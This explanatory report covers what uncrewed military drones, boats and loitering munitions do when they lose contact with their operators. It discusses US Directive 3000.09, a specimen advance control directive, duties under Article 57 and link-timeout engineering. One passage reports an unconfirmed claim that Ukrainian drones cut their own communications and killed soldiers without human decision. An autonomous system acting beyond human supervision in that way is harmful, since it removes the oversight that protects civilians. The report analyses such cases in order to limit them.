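# Military machines out of contact: delegating decisions, recording them and reporting back

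## What happens when a military machine loses contact with its commanders

Uncrewed military machines include aerial drones, drone boats, underwater vehicles and loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle an area until a target appears. People direct most of them by radio or satellite. "Lost link" means that commands no longer reach the machine, its reports no longer reach the operator, or both. Once the machine's software classifies the link as lost, it starts a fallback behaviour that someone set beforehand, such as stopping, turning for home or carrying on with the task.

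In August 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide, with no enemy involved. About two dozen boats drifted out of contact for almost an hour and the test halted, according to Navy documents described in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Navy had been warned of Starlink's limits that April, when it tested several boats and flying drones at once and the traffic was more than the network could carry steadily. "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load," the Navy wrote in its safety report, which also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

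Futurism's *Hefty Payload* reports the Navy's troubles alongside Starlink's advertised average uptime of more than 99.9 percent. Downtime of 0.1 percent would be about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. That would hardly matter to a boat if it were spread over thousands of gaps of a few seconds, but a single outage of that length would last a whole night. Every boat on the network also loses contact at the same moment, so sending more boats gives no protection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk. He may well be right, but then much depends on what the boats do while they are out of contact.

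### Uplink and downlink

The machine receives commands over an uplink and sends back its position, its condition and usually video over a downlink. The two links often use different frequencies and transmitters, so one can fail while the other works.

If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch a boat close in on a fishing vessel but cannot stop it. The boat's software, receiving no commands, will eventually start the fallback. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still give orders but cannot see what the boat is doing, and may be relying on a picture that froze forty seconds ago. The software may not detect a fault, because commands keep arriving. If both links fail, the operator can neither watch nor intervene, and people can later learn what happened only from the machine's memory, witnesses or wreckage.

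Losing satellite navigation is a separate problem from losing contact. Jamming often causes both at once, but a boat can lose one and keep the other. Engineers have made real progress on navigating without satellites, though this is a narrower achievement than getting a machine to decide unaided what to do during a mission. In October 2026 the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, a US Navy development centre, announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a pitching vessel without GPS or a pilot, using only its own cameras, motion sensors and electronics, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026).

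### Why links fail

Jamming drowns the wanted signal in radio noise, and it is more effective the closer the jammer is to the receiver. In open air the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the noise arrives (10/1)² = 100 times stronger than the command. The operator's receiver is much farther from the jammer, so a pilot may lose control of a drone and still see its video. In Ukraine jamming has brought down thousands of drones early, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

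Terrain can block a link without any enemy interference. Radio signals at the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and the curve of the earth block them. A common rule puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For a boat with a 3-metre antenna and a shore station with a 30-metre mast, that gives about 30 kilometres. Beyond that distance, the boat needs a relay or a satellite. A satellite link requires the antenna to keep the satellite in view. The Hornet, a foreign-supplied strike drone that Ukrainian forces control through a Starlink terminal, can lose its signal in a steep dive during the last seconds before impact.

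Seawater blocks radio more than any hill does, because it conducts electricity and absorbs radio energy. A 10-megahertz signal drops to roughly a third of its strength every 8 centimetres. Even a signal at 20 kilohertz, which navies use for very slow messages to submarines, weakens that much in less than 2 metres. Underwater vehicles therefore communicate by sound, which takes about ten seconds to travel 15 kilometres and carries little data, so a lost link is closer to normal for them than to an emergency.

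Contact can also be lost through ordinary failures of equipment and organisation. Radios break, software hangs, and too many vehicles may share one connection. In a US Navy test in July 2025, Reuters reported, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. A provider can also withdraw the service. According to earlier Reuters reporting, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops during an attempt to retake territory. The people controlling the machines may also be lost. The US Navy first sent a drone boat to sea with a carrier strike group in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the worry that an enemy may sink the controlling ship and leave its drones in working order with no one in charge of them.

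Machines sometimes go silent on purpose. A transmitter gives away its position to anyone with a direction finder, so a commander may order a boat to send nothing for hours. In a more extreme case, according to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any human involvement in the decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim with appropriate caution.

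Most of these causes look the same from aboard the machine, which simply stops receiving messages, but they call for very different responses. An overloaded network may recover in a minute if everyone waits, a jammer probably means that an enemy is close, and a sunken mothership will never reply. Whoever writes the fallback has to choose a response that is tolerable in all of these cases or give the software a way to tell them apart.

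### Who, or what, picks the target

The most widely used definitions for weapons come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A human-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The department used "human-supervised" in its 2012 policy and now uses "operator-supervised" for much the same idea.

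Losing contact affects these weapons differently. The semi-autonomous missile remains semi-autonomous, because a human chose its target before the link was lost. The human-supervised weapon loses the supervision that set it apart, because without an uplink its supervisor cannot intervene. Unless its software stops it from attacking, it is then for practical purposes an autonomous weapon.

Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, it can be unclear which targets it may attack. Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but never a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* imagines a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator in contact with the drones could decide whether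 they may hunt for the tanks one by one, but without contact, that depends on what someone wrote into the software before launch, or failed to write.

These categories concern the use of force, but most of what a machine does while out of contact is something else, such as steering, avoiding collisions, watching and saving fuel. A machine's actions can be remotely controlled, pre-programmed or chosen onboard. Under remote control, a person turns the rudder, which is no longer possible once the uplink is lost. A pre-programmed action is one that a person set earlier, for example "at 22:00 go to this point and circle". In an onboard choice, software decides something its instructions left open, such as which of two radar contacts to follow. A reviewer who has to approve a system can read a pre-programmed route in advance and object to it, but an onboard choice depends on sensor readings that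 do not exist yet. For those choices, the reviewer can only ask how the software has behaved in tests and what limits have been placed on it.

The same hardware can also operate under different kinds of control. Anduril's Altius drones can run an entire mission by themselves, according to Just Security, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each target. The two uses differ in the drone's permission state, meaning the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. If that state changes when the link drops, the drone may become a different kind of weapon mid-flight.

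### Why the problem has grown

In June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones by truck to the edges of Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft there. Operators chose the targets, and when the signal failed, onboard software kept the drones on their route and finished the strike. At about that time, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that neither side was yet deploying AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That soon changed. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates the large-scale spread of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

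The usual way to handle a lost link is target lock. The pilot marks an object on the video feed, and the software then tracks it and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if the link fails. In *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, says that a large share of current Ukrainian drones have this function. He insists that they are not fully autonomous weapons, since a person still picks the target. If he is right, these weapons are semi-autonomous and operate out of contact only during the final approach.

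Outsiders have trouble checking that. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, reporters found it very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike by the Hornet, one of the drones Zhluktenko names, and its maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to discuss the piloting system. Jamming is one reason to make drones more autonomous. Another, as Mykyta Rozhkov of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics points out, is that autonomous functions let one operator run more drones at once, which matters to the smaller army. An operator with many drones has less attention for each, so people may exercise less judgement over each drone than they used to, even when the link works.

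The United States wants to move quickly in the same direction. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the services. He concluded from Ukraine that the military needs an adaptable system that links procurement to combat and lets troops and engineers revise their tools quickly, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. The command needs legislation, but the memo adds that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified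 Command*, which covers an earlier and smaller version of the plan, cites a budget proposal of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

Updating a machine's software quickly is a military advantage, but it makes lost contact harder to manage. If the software changes every few weeks, what the machine does when it loses contact may no longer be what testers approved.

### Two questions, and a boat to ask them about

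A military machine that loses contact with its commanders may stay within what it was allowed to do, yet leave no way to show this afterwards. A drone, for example, may sink with the only proof. A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2 munitions attacking retreating forces in Libya with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted autonomously, which its Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes. Small Wars Journal predicts more such disputes, because a weapon that works with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video.

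An imaginary patrol boat makes the questions easier to work through. Similar boats are already in use. In June 2026 a US Navy drone boat built by the Texas firm Saronic picked up a helicopter crew downed at sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The imaginary boat watches a rectangle of sea 20 nautical miles long and 10 wide, starting 40 miles from the coast. That is too far for direct radio to its shore station, so it depends on a satellite terminal. It has radar, cameras and a semi-autonomous gun, which may fire only at a target the operator has selected. It cruises at 8 knots. At 20:00 the link fails in both directions, and at 06:00 it comes back.

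In ten hours out of contact, the boat can travel 80 nautical miles at 8 knots. Judging only from its last position report, it could by morning be anywhere in a circle of about 20,000 square nautical miles, a hundred times the area it was supposed to watch. Suppose it is found at 06:00 inside its assigned rectangle, undamaged and with all its ammunition aboard. The full magazine is good evidence that the gun did not fire, but it doesn't show whether the boat left its area at midnight and came back, or spent twenty minutes with the gun trained on a fishing crew.

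## Deciding before launch what the machine may do alone

The patrol boat's orders must cover the ten hours without contact, or nobody can judge whether it kept within them. While the link works, a commander can decide case by case whether the boat should approach a vessel, keep away from it or come home early. After 20:00 no new permission can reach the boat, so until 06:00 it has only the authority it had when the link failed. A person must therefore settle beforehand the questions that would normally come up during the night.

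The grant of authority should start with a list of specific tasks. "Patrol the area" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether the boat may follow a suspicious vessel out of the area. The grant also needs a boundary and a time at which the authority ends even if contact has not returned. Otherwise the authority lasts until the boat runs out of fuel. The grant should list the classes of object the boat may track and, separately, the classes it may attack. Protected places, such as a neighbour's territorial waters, an oil platform or a harbour full of fishing boats, should be marked on the chart as no-go zones. A hospital ship needs protection too, but it moves, so coordinates alone are not enough. The commander must also choose the events that end a task early, such as a failed radar, doubt about the boat's own position or people in the water. The grant must name an officer who answers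 for it, so that people know who made the decision even if they later dispute responsibility.

Some of these limits are more dependable than others. The boat needs only a clock to keep a time limit. It needs a way to determine its position to stay inside an area, and jamming can prevent that. Its software must distinguish a trawler from a naval supply ship, at night in a swell, to respect a list of target classes, and it may get this wrong without any sign of the error. A reviewer should therefore want time and area limits tight enough to keep the mission tolerable even when the recognition software makes a mistake.

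### What American policy requires

American policy used to address lost communications explicitly. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as the patrol boat's gun, to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

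The department cancelled the 2012 text in January 2023, and the replacement does not contain that sentence. Copies of the old version still circulate, including one at an official Pentagon web address, so it is easy to cite a rule that has lapsed.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text has a similar effect through its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which applies whether or not the link is working. If the patrol boat's designers had set its gun to choose its own targets from 20:00, the boat would have an autonomous mode. The department requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode, unless it fits one of a few exemptions. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development. Two of them and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before it enters service.

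So the department requires high-level permission for a gun that starts picking targets when the link fails, but does not forbid it. The same was arguably true before 2023, because the 2012 text also let senior officials approve weapons outside the ordinary rules. The 2023 revision removed a requirement, which an engineer could check directly by cutting the link and watching whether the gun chose a new target. The current definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, which is harder to test.

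Elsewhere in the 2023 text, the department counts degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and says this does not mean removing all risk by never engaging targets. A designer can therefore comply while accepting some chance that the weapon will engage a wrong target when the link is lost, if the officials who review the weapon find that chance acceptable.

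Another rule matters more for a machine on its own. In 2012 the department required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe that matched the intentions of its commander and operator. In 2023 it added a geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". When the link is down it cannot obtain input, so it has to terminate. This is a strict and good rule for lost contact, but it works only if the software can detect that the weapon has crossed a limit, and only if someone set that limit. The department leaves the hours and the boundaries to commanders and operators, and if they never wrote any down, the software has nothing to compare the weapon's behaviour with.

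The exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons deserves a second look from anyone approving a drone boat. The 2012 text exempted human-supervised weapons that defended crewed installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 text extends the exemption to operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. If the patrol boat carried a second gun that shot down incoming drones by itself while an operator stood ready to stop it, the programme could probably use this exemption. But with the link down from 20:00, the operator could not stop the gun. Either the gun should lock when the link fails, or the design should go to the senior officials for review.

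The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the patrol boat without its gun. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms make it differ "substantially" from the approved version, but the directive gives no measure of how much change is substantial. A unit that updates its software every few weeks may therefore have to argue over which updates require a new review. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 clause lacks that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out a legal review.

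These rules may soon change. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The same month, President Donald Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. A Senate panel has also approved rules of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

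No replacement for the 2023 text appears to have come out by early December 2026, so that text is the one to work from. Anyone about to approve a system should still check the department's current issuances first. In any new version, what will matter most for lost contact is whether the department restores the 2012 sentence and whether it keeps the duty to end an engagement that goes outside its time or area.

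### A specimen directive for the patrol boat

Directive 3000.09 governs how the department designs and approves weapons, but a commander still has to write the orders for a particular mission. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander sets out before a mission what a machine may do while nobody can intervene, and who answers for it. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that a military ought to have such a document if it considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, but does not argue that such weapons are justified.

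The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people who know the operation. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed that suits human attention, slowing down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speeding up an undersea patrol on which little happens for days. At twenty times normal speed, the patrol boat's ten-hour night would take half an hour to watch, so the commander could see several versions in a morning, including ones in which the mission goes badly.

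Devitt lists nine indicative contents and leaves the specifics to each state. For the patrol boat, a short version might look like this.

| Devitt's item | Specimen entry for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| 1. Description of the capability | Cruises at 8 knots. Radar, cameras, one satellite terminal, one semi-autonomous gun. No backup link: shore radio reaches about 30 km, and the patrol area starts 74 km out. |
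| 2. Operational context | Valid for waves up to 2.5 metres and for the fishing traffic seen in the past week. Not valid if a naval exercise or a rescue operation is under way in the area. |
| 3. Mission types and parameters | Watch and record vessels inside the rectangle. Do not follow any vessel out of it. Stay 500 metres from other vessels. Authority ends after 12 hours without contact, or at once if the boat cannot fix its position; it then follows its approved recovery instructions. |
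| 4. Governance and legal obligations | Collision regulations, law of armed conflict, current rules of engagement. Legal adviser's name and date of review. |
| 5. Commander's goals and risk preferences | Missing a vessel is acceptable. Losing the boat is acceptable. Endangering a fishing crew is not. |
| 6. Lines of responsibility | The named watch commander answers for the tasks and limits, the operator for orders given before the loss, and the manufacturer for the gun lock and steering working as tested. |
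| 7. Safety processes | Gun locks and points fore and aft when the software judges the link lost. Earlier target selections lapse. Only a fresh operator command unlocks it. |
| 8. Damage and retrieval | If the engine fails, show lights and switch on the emergency beacon. A named vessel recovers the boat. |
| 9. Records | Save position, permission state, gun status and all radar contacts, and hand them over when contact returns. |

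The first two items determine when the grant stops applying. If the commander approved a patrol among thirty fishing boats and the boat meets three hundred, it is no longer on the mission the commander rehearsed. The third item, "parameters", has to cover the most, because Devitt's list has no separate heading for a time limit, protected places or conditions that end the mission. On a real form each of these should have its own line, because a signatory can easily overlook a limit that nobody was asked to fill in.

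The fourth item ties the document to existing law and rules of engagement. The fifth is difficult because software needs a specific figure, such as the 500 metres. A human crew can work with "be careful around the fishermen", and Devitt points out that orders to people usually leave them room to interpret. For software, somebody has to turn the commander's attitude to risk into numbers, and the commander should see those numbers before signing.

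In the sixth item, Devitt separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. If the gun lock fails, the inquiry starts with the builder, but the watch commander is responsible for a badly drawn rectangle. Devitt expects the officer who signs to know the machine intimately. More senior officers can work from a summary but still accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

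Safety and retrieval, the seventh and eighth items, raise the question of whether an uncrewed vessel should help civilians on a stranded boat if helping would give away its position. Devitt asks this without answering it, and the specimen does not cover it either. A line such as "on finding people in distress, stop, stand by and broadcast on the distress channel" would fill the gap. On a secret mission, a commander might be tempted to write a less humane instruction, but a person would then have made that choice and put their name to it. The ninth item matters only if the record survives and reaches someone who can read it.

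Such a document can be part of a wider system of control. Australia's system, which Devitt uses as a case study, spreads the decisions over five stages, from law and design to the decision to employ a weapon. Targeting permissions and operating limits belong to the final stage, and the forces must keep an auditable trail throughout. Devitt admits that the first advance control directive for a new machine would be laborious, but later ones could draw on a library of earlier documents and tests. That is convenient but also a little worrying, since a commander in a hurry may approve last month's limits without checking that they suit tonight's sea conditions.

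### How far the medical comparison holds

Devitt takes the model from advance care directives in medicine, which let patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation before they become unable to speak for themselves. In both settings, a person makes a decision whose consequences, possibly fatal, come later. A medical directive carries more legal weight when the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. Devitt argues that, by the same reasoning, a commander who received only selected facts before signing has not made a free decision and cannot be morally responsible for the outcome.

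In medicine, however, Devitt acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that these directives have no link to the outcomes that matter, although they have been of some use to dementia patients and to elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Illness changes quickly, and the choice that arises is often not the one the patient discussed. A commander also faces an enemy who is trying to create situations that nobody discussed.

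Devitt replies that people can limit a machine in ways they cannot limit a patient's illness. In Devitt's view, the machine will not withdraw from the agreement or depart from the authorised actions, and a commander may be able to plan acceptably for a small set of functions. This argument is convincing for the gun lock but much less so for choices made onboard, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

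There are two further differences. A medical directive goes to a relative or doctor, who can consider what the patient would have wanted in a situation the document does not cover, but nobody is aboard the boat to do that. And a patient who refuses treatment accepts a risk to their own life, while a commander who authorises an attack imposes a risk on other people. Devitt considers part of this objection and answers that commanders do risk legal liability and the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. That is true, but the fishing crew never agreed to be put at risk. The analogy therefore supports prohibitions set in advance much better than it supports permission to attack.

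### The duty to call off an attack

Permission to attack is legally difficult because of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. The article requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law that binds every state. The problem is clearest on land, because Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions" for operations at sea that do not endanger civilians on land.

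Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition against a radar truck at 20:00, and the link fails at 20:10. At 20:20 the operator learns by telephone that an ambulance convoy has stopped beside the truck. The operator now knows that the attack should not go ahead but cannot stop it.

Lawyers could read the duty narrowly, so that it binds only people who know of the problem and can still act. On that reading the operator has done nothing wrong, and neither has a gunner when a civilian walks into the path of a shell already in the air. The Red Cross's wording of the customary rule, which requires everything "feasible", fits this view fairly well. But a shell is in the air for only a minute or two. If the same excuse applied to a weapon that searches for targets for ten hours, a military could escape the duty by building weapons it cannot contact. Article 57 makes that difficult because it also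 requires constant care to spare civilians and feasible precautions from those who plan an attack, and anyone planning an attack in a jammed area can foresee that the link may fail.

The planner can set limits that end an attack without a cancel order. If the operator had authorised an attack only on that truck, in that field, until 20:15, the munition would have had to break off then, and the ambulances that arrived five minutes later would have been safe from it. The American rule on ending engagements outside a set time and area applies the same principle, as do older treaty rules that require some mines and torpedoes to become harmless.

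If the ambulances had arrived at 20:12, the limits would not have helped. A limit fixed in advance reflects what the commander knew at the time, and that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour of an event that would make a commander withdraw permission. The risk is about 1 percent over half an hour and about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) over ten hours. The 2 percent is invented and the real figure will vary widely from place to place, but such an event is always more likely during a long silence than a short one.

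Targets also move. If the patrol boat's operator selects a vessel capable of 10 knots just before the link fails, ten minutes later that vessel could be anywhere within a circle of about 9 square nautical miles. After an hour the circle covers 314 square nautical miles, more than the boat's whole patrol area of 200. As long as the boat's radar has tracked the vessel without a break, the operator's selection still identifies a particular vessel. Once the track breaks, the software has to decide whether a new contact is the old target, so it is effectively choosing targets. The specimen avoids this problem by letting every selection lapse when the link fails.

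Under Devitt's scheme, the machine would check for changed circumstances by comparing its sensor reports with baseline data and scenarios in the directive, and a large difference could be a reason to stop. This would help with a crowd, a red cross on a roof or a sudden increase in traffic, if the software recognises them. But Devitt warns that a sensor may report a truck with 95 percent confidence when it is looking at cardboard wheels that an enemy made to fool it. Sensors also can't detect some changes at all. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at 23:00, the sea will look the same as before, and only a time limit that has already run out will keep the weapon from attacking.

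Problems of this kind have led the Red Cross to argue for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, Devitt reports. A weapon out of contact cannot meet the demand for intervention, however carefully someone set its limits. Commanders object that if jamming disarms a weapon, the enemy will jam it. That is a good argument for letting a munition finish an attack on a target that a person chose a few minutes earlier. It is much weaker for a ten-hour patrol, because by the end the permission rests on information that nobody has been able to check since the evening before.

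### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits of this kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target the weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations. A commander would write largely the same limits into a grant of authority, but the group said only that states "should" set them, so each state can decide how far to go.

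The group went on to draft elements of an international instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A gun that chose its own targets only after losing its link would seem to fit. The group adopted its final report, including a set of elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor alter existing ones, according to another United Nations transcript.

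The treaty's review conference in November was to decide whether such limits would become binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed fifteen days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

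The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

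*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. The experts have until 2028 to finish their text, and states may then choose to make it voluntary. Until states decide, how long a weapon may search for targets while out of contact depends on existing law, its government's policy and the officer who signs its orders.

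## Telling when contact is lost and when it has returned

Under the specimen directive, the patrol boat's gun locks and the operator's target selections lapse once the software judges the link lost. The software must infer the loss from the fact that messages have stopped arriving, because it cannot observe a broken link directly. Similarly, in an ordinary computer network, a computer that receives nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is merely slow. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) starts from this difficulty and compares ways to detect failures.

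### Heartbeats and timeouts

The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals so that its absence shows the link has failed. On radio links, drones and ground stations typically send one a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five misses, according to *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of the documentation for MAVLink, a message format many drones use. Aboard the patrol boat, each heartbeat from the shore resets a timer to zero. If the timer reaches a set value, the link timeout, the software marks the link as lost and starts the fallback.

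Manufacturers choose very different timeouts. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manual for its Evo Tactical drone, gives a default of 60 seconds. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* gives 10 seconds for the equivalent setting, which the user can change to anything from 5 to 300. DeltaQuad lists a return to the landing site as the default response, but a drone flying a planned mission will by default carry on with it, because crews who fly in stealth mode expect to lose contact. This exception appears in a warning lower down, so a hasty reader could miss it.

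The machine continues with its last instruction until the timeout expires. At 8 knots the patrol boat covers 41 metres in ten seconds and 247 metres in a minute, about half the distance it must keep from other vessels. The delay is most dangerous when a person is steering by hand. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for an open-source autopilot, warns that the vehicle keeps flying on the pilot's old command until the timeout triggers, so this timeout must be short. PX4 then allows a second delay, in which the drone hovers or circles, waiting for the pilot to reconnect.

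A machine can keep receiving heartbeats after its operator has lost contact with it. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, which documents a software library for controlling drones, says the library keeps sending heartbeats even when the operator's application has frozen. An optional watchdog stops them unless the application keeps confirming that it is working, but it is off by default. Even with the watchdog on, heartbeats don't show that anyone is at the console or that the downlink, which can fail separately, is working. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, describes a setting that makes the software also start the fallback when the radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing from the aircraft.

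### How long to wait

A short timeout causes false alarms, and a long one leaves the boat following old instructions after the link has failed. Suppose the boat should receive one heartbeat per second, or 36,000 in ten hours, and each has a 20 percent chance of being lost, independently of the others. If the software raises the alarm after five misses in a row, each false alarm consists of one heartbeat that arrives, with probability 0.8, and then five that do not, with probability 0.2⁵. The expected number in ten hours is 36,000 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or about nine. For ten misses it is 36,000 × 0.8 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.003, which is one false alarm in roughly 340 ten-hour nights. Each extra second of waiting divides the expected number of false alarms by five, so if losses are independent, ten seconds looks ample and DeltaQuad's 60 looks excessive.

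But real losses come in bursts, because whatever blocked one heartbeat is usually still there a second later. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) criticised earlier detectors for handling these bursts badly. Engineers often describe bursts with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which the link switches between a good state, where every message arrives, and a bad one, where none does. If p is the chance at each step of going from good to bad, and r the chance of going back, the share of messages lost is p/(p + r) and the average burst lasts 1/r messages (*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, 2026).

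To keep the loss at 20 percent with bursts that average five misses, r must be 0.2 and p must be 0.05. The link then enters the bad state 36,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 1,440 times in ten hours, and a burst reaches k misses with probability 0.8 to the power k − 1.

| Misses in a row before the alarm | Distance the boat travels meanwhile | False alarms in ten hours, independent losses | False alarms in ten hours, losses in bursts |
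|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 m | 9 | 590 |
| 10 | 41 m | 0.003 | 193 |
| 60 | 247 m | practically none | 0.003 |

Both links lose the same share of messages, yet the second needs a 60-second timeout to do as well as the first does with a 10-second one. The average loss rate is therefore little help in choosing a timeout. A reviewer should ask for the distribution of gap lengths and check that any simulated link really produces bursts. In earlier versions of the setup that *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* examined, the network emulator received only one of the two settings, so a profile meant to produce bursts produced independent losses.

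Sending every message twice helps less when losses come in bursts than when they are independent. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of cooperating robots, robots that sent redundant copies completed 86.1 percent of their waypoints when 40 percent of messages were lost independently of one another, against 55.0 percent for robots that did not. The advantage narrowed with bursts because both copies were likely to be lost in the same burst.

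### What real gaps look like

Measurements of Starlink suggest that most outages are short. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,755 outages over three months in 2023 at terminals on the Pacific coast of North America. About 87 percent lasted less than two seconds, 2.73 percent lasted more than five, and the longest lasted 31 seconds. A five-second timeout for declaring contact lost would have given roughly one false alarm a day, and a 60-second timeout none.

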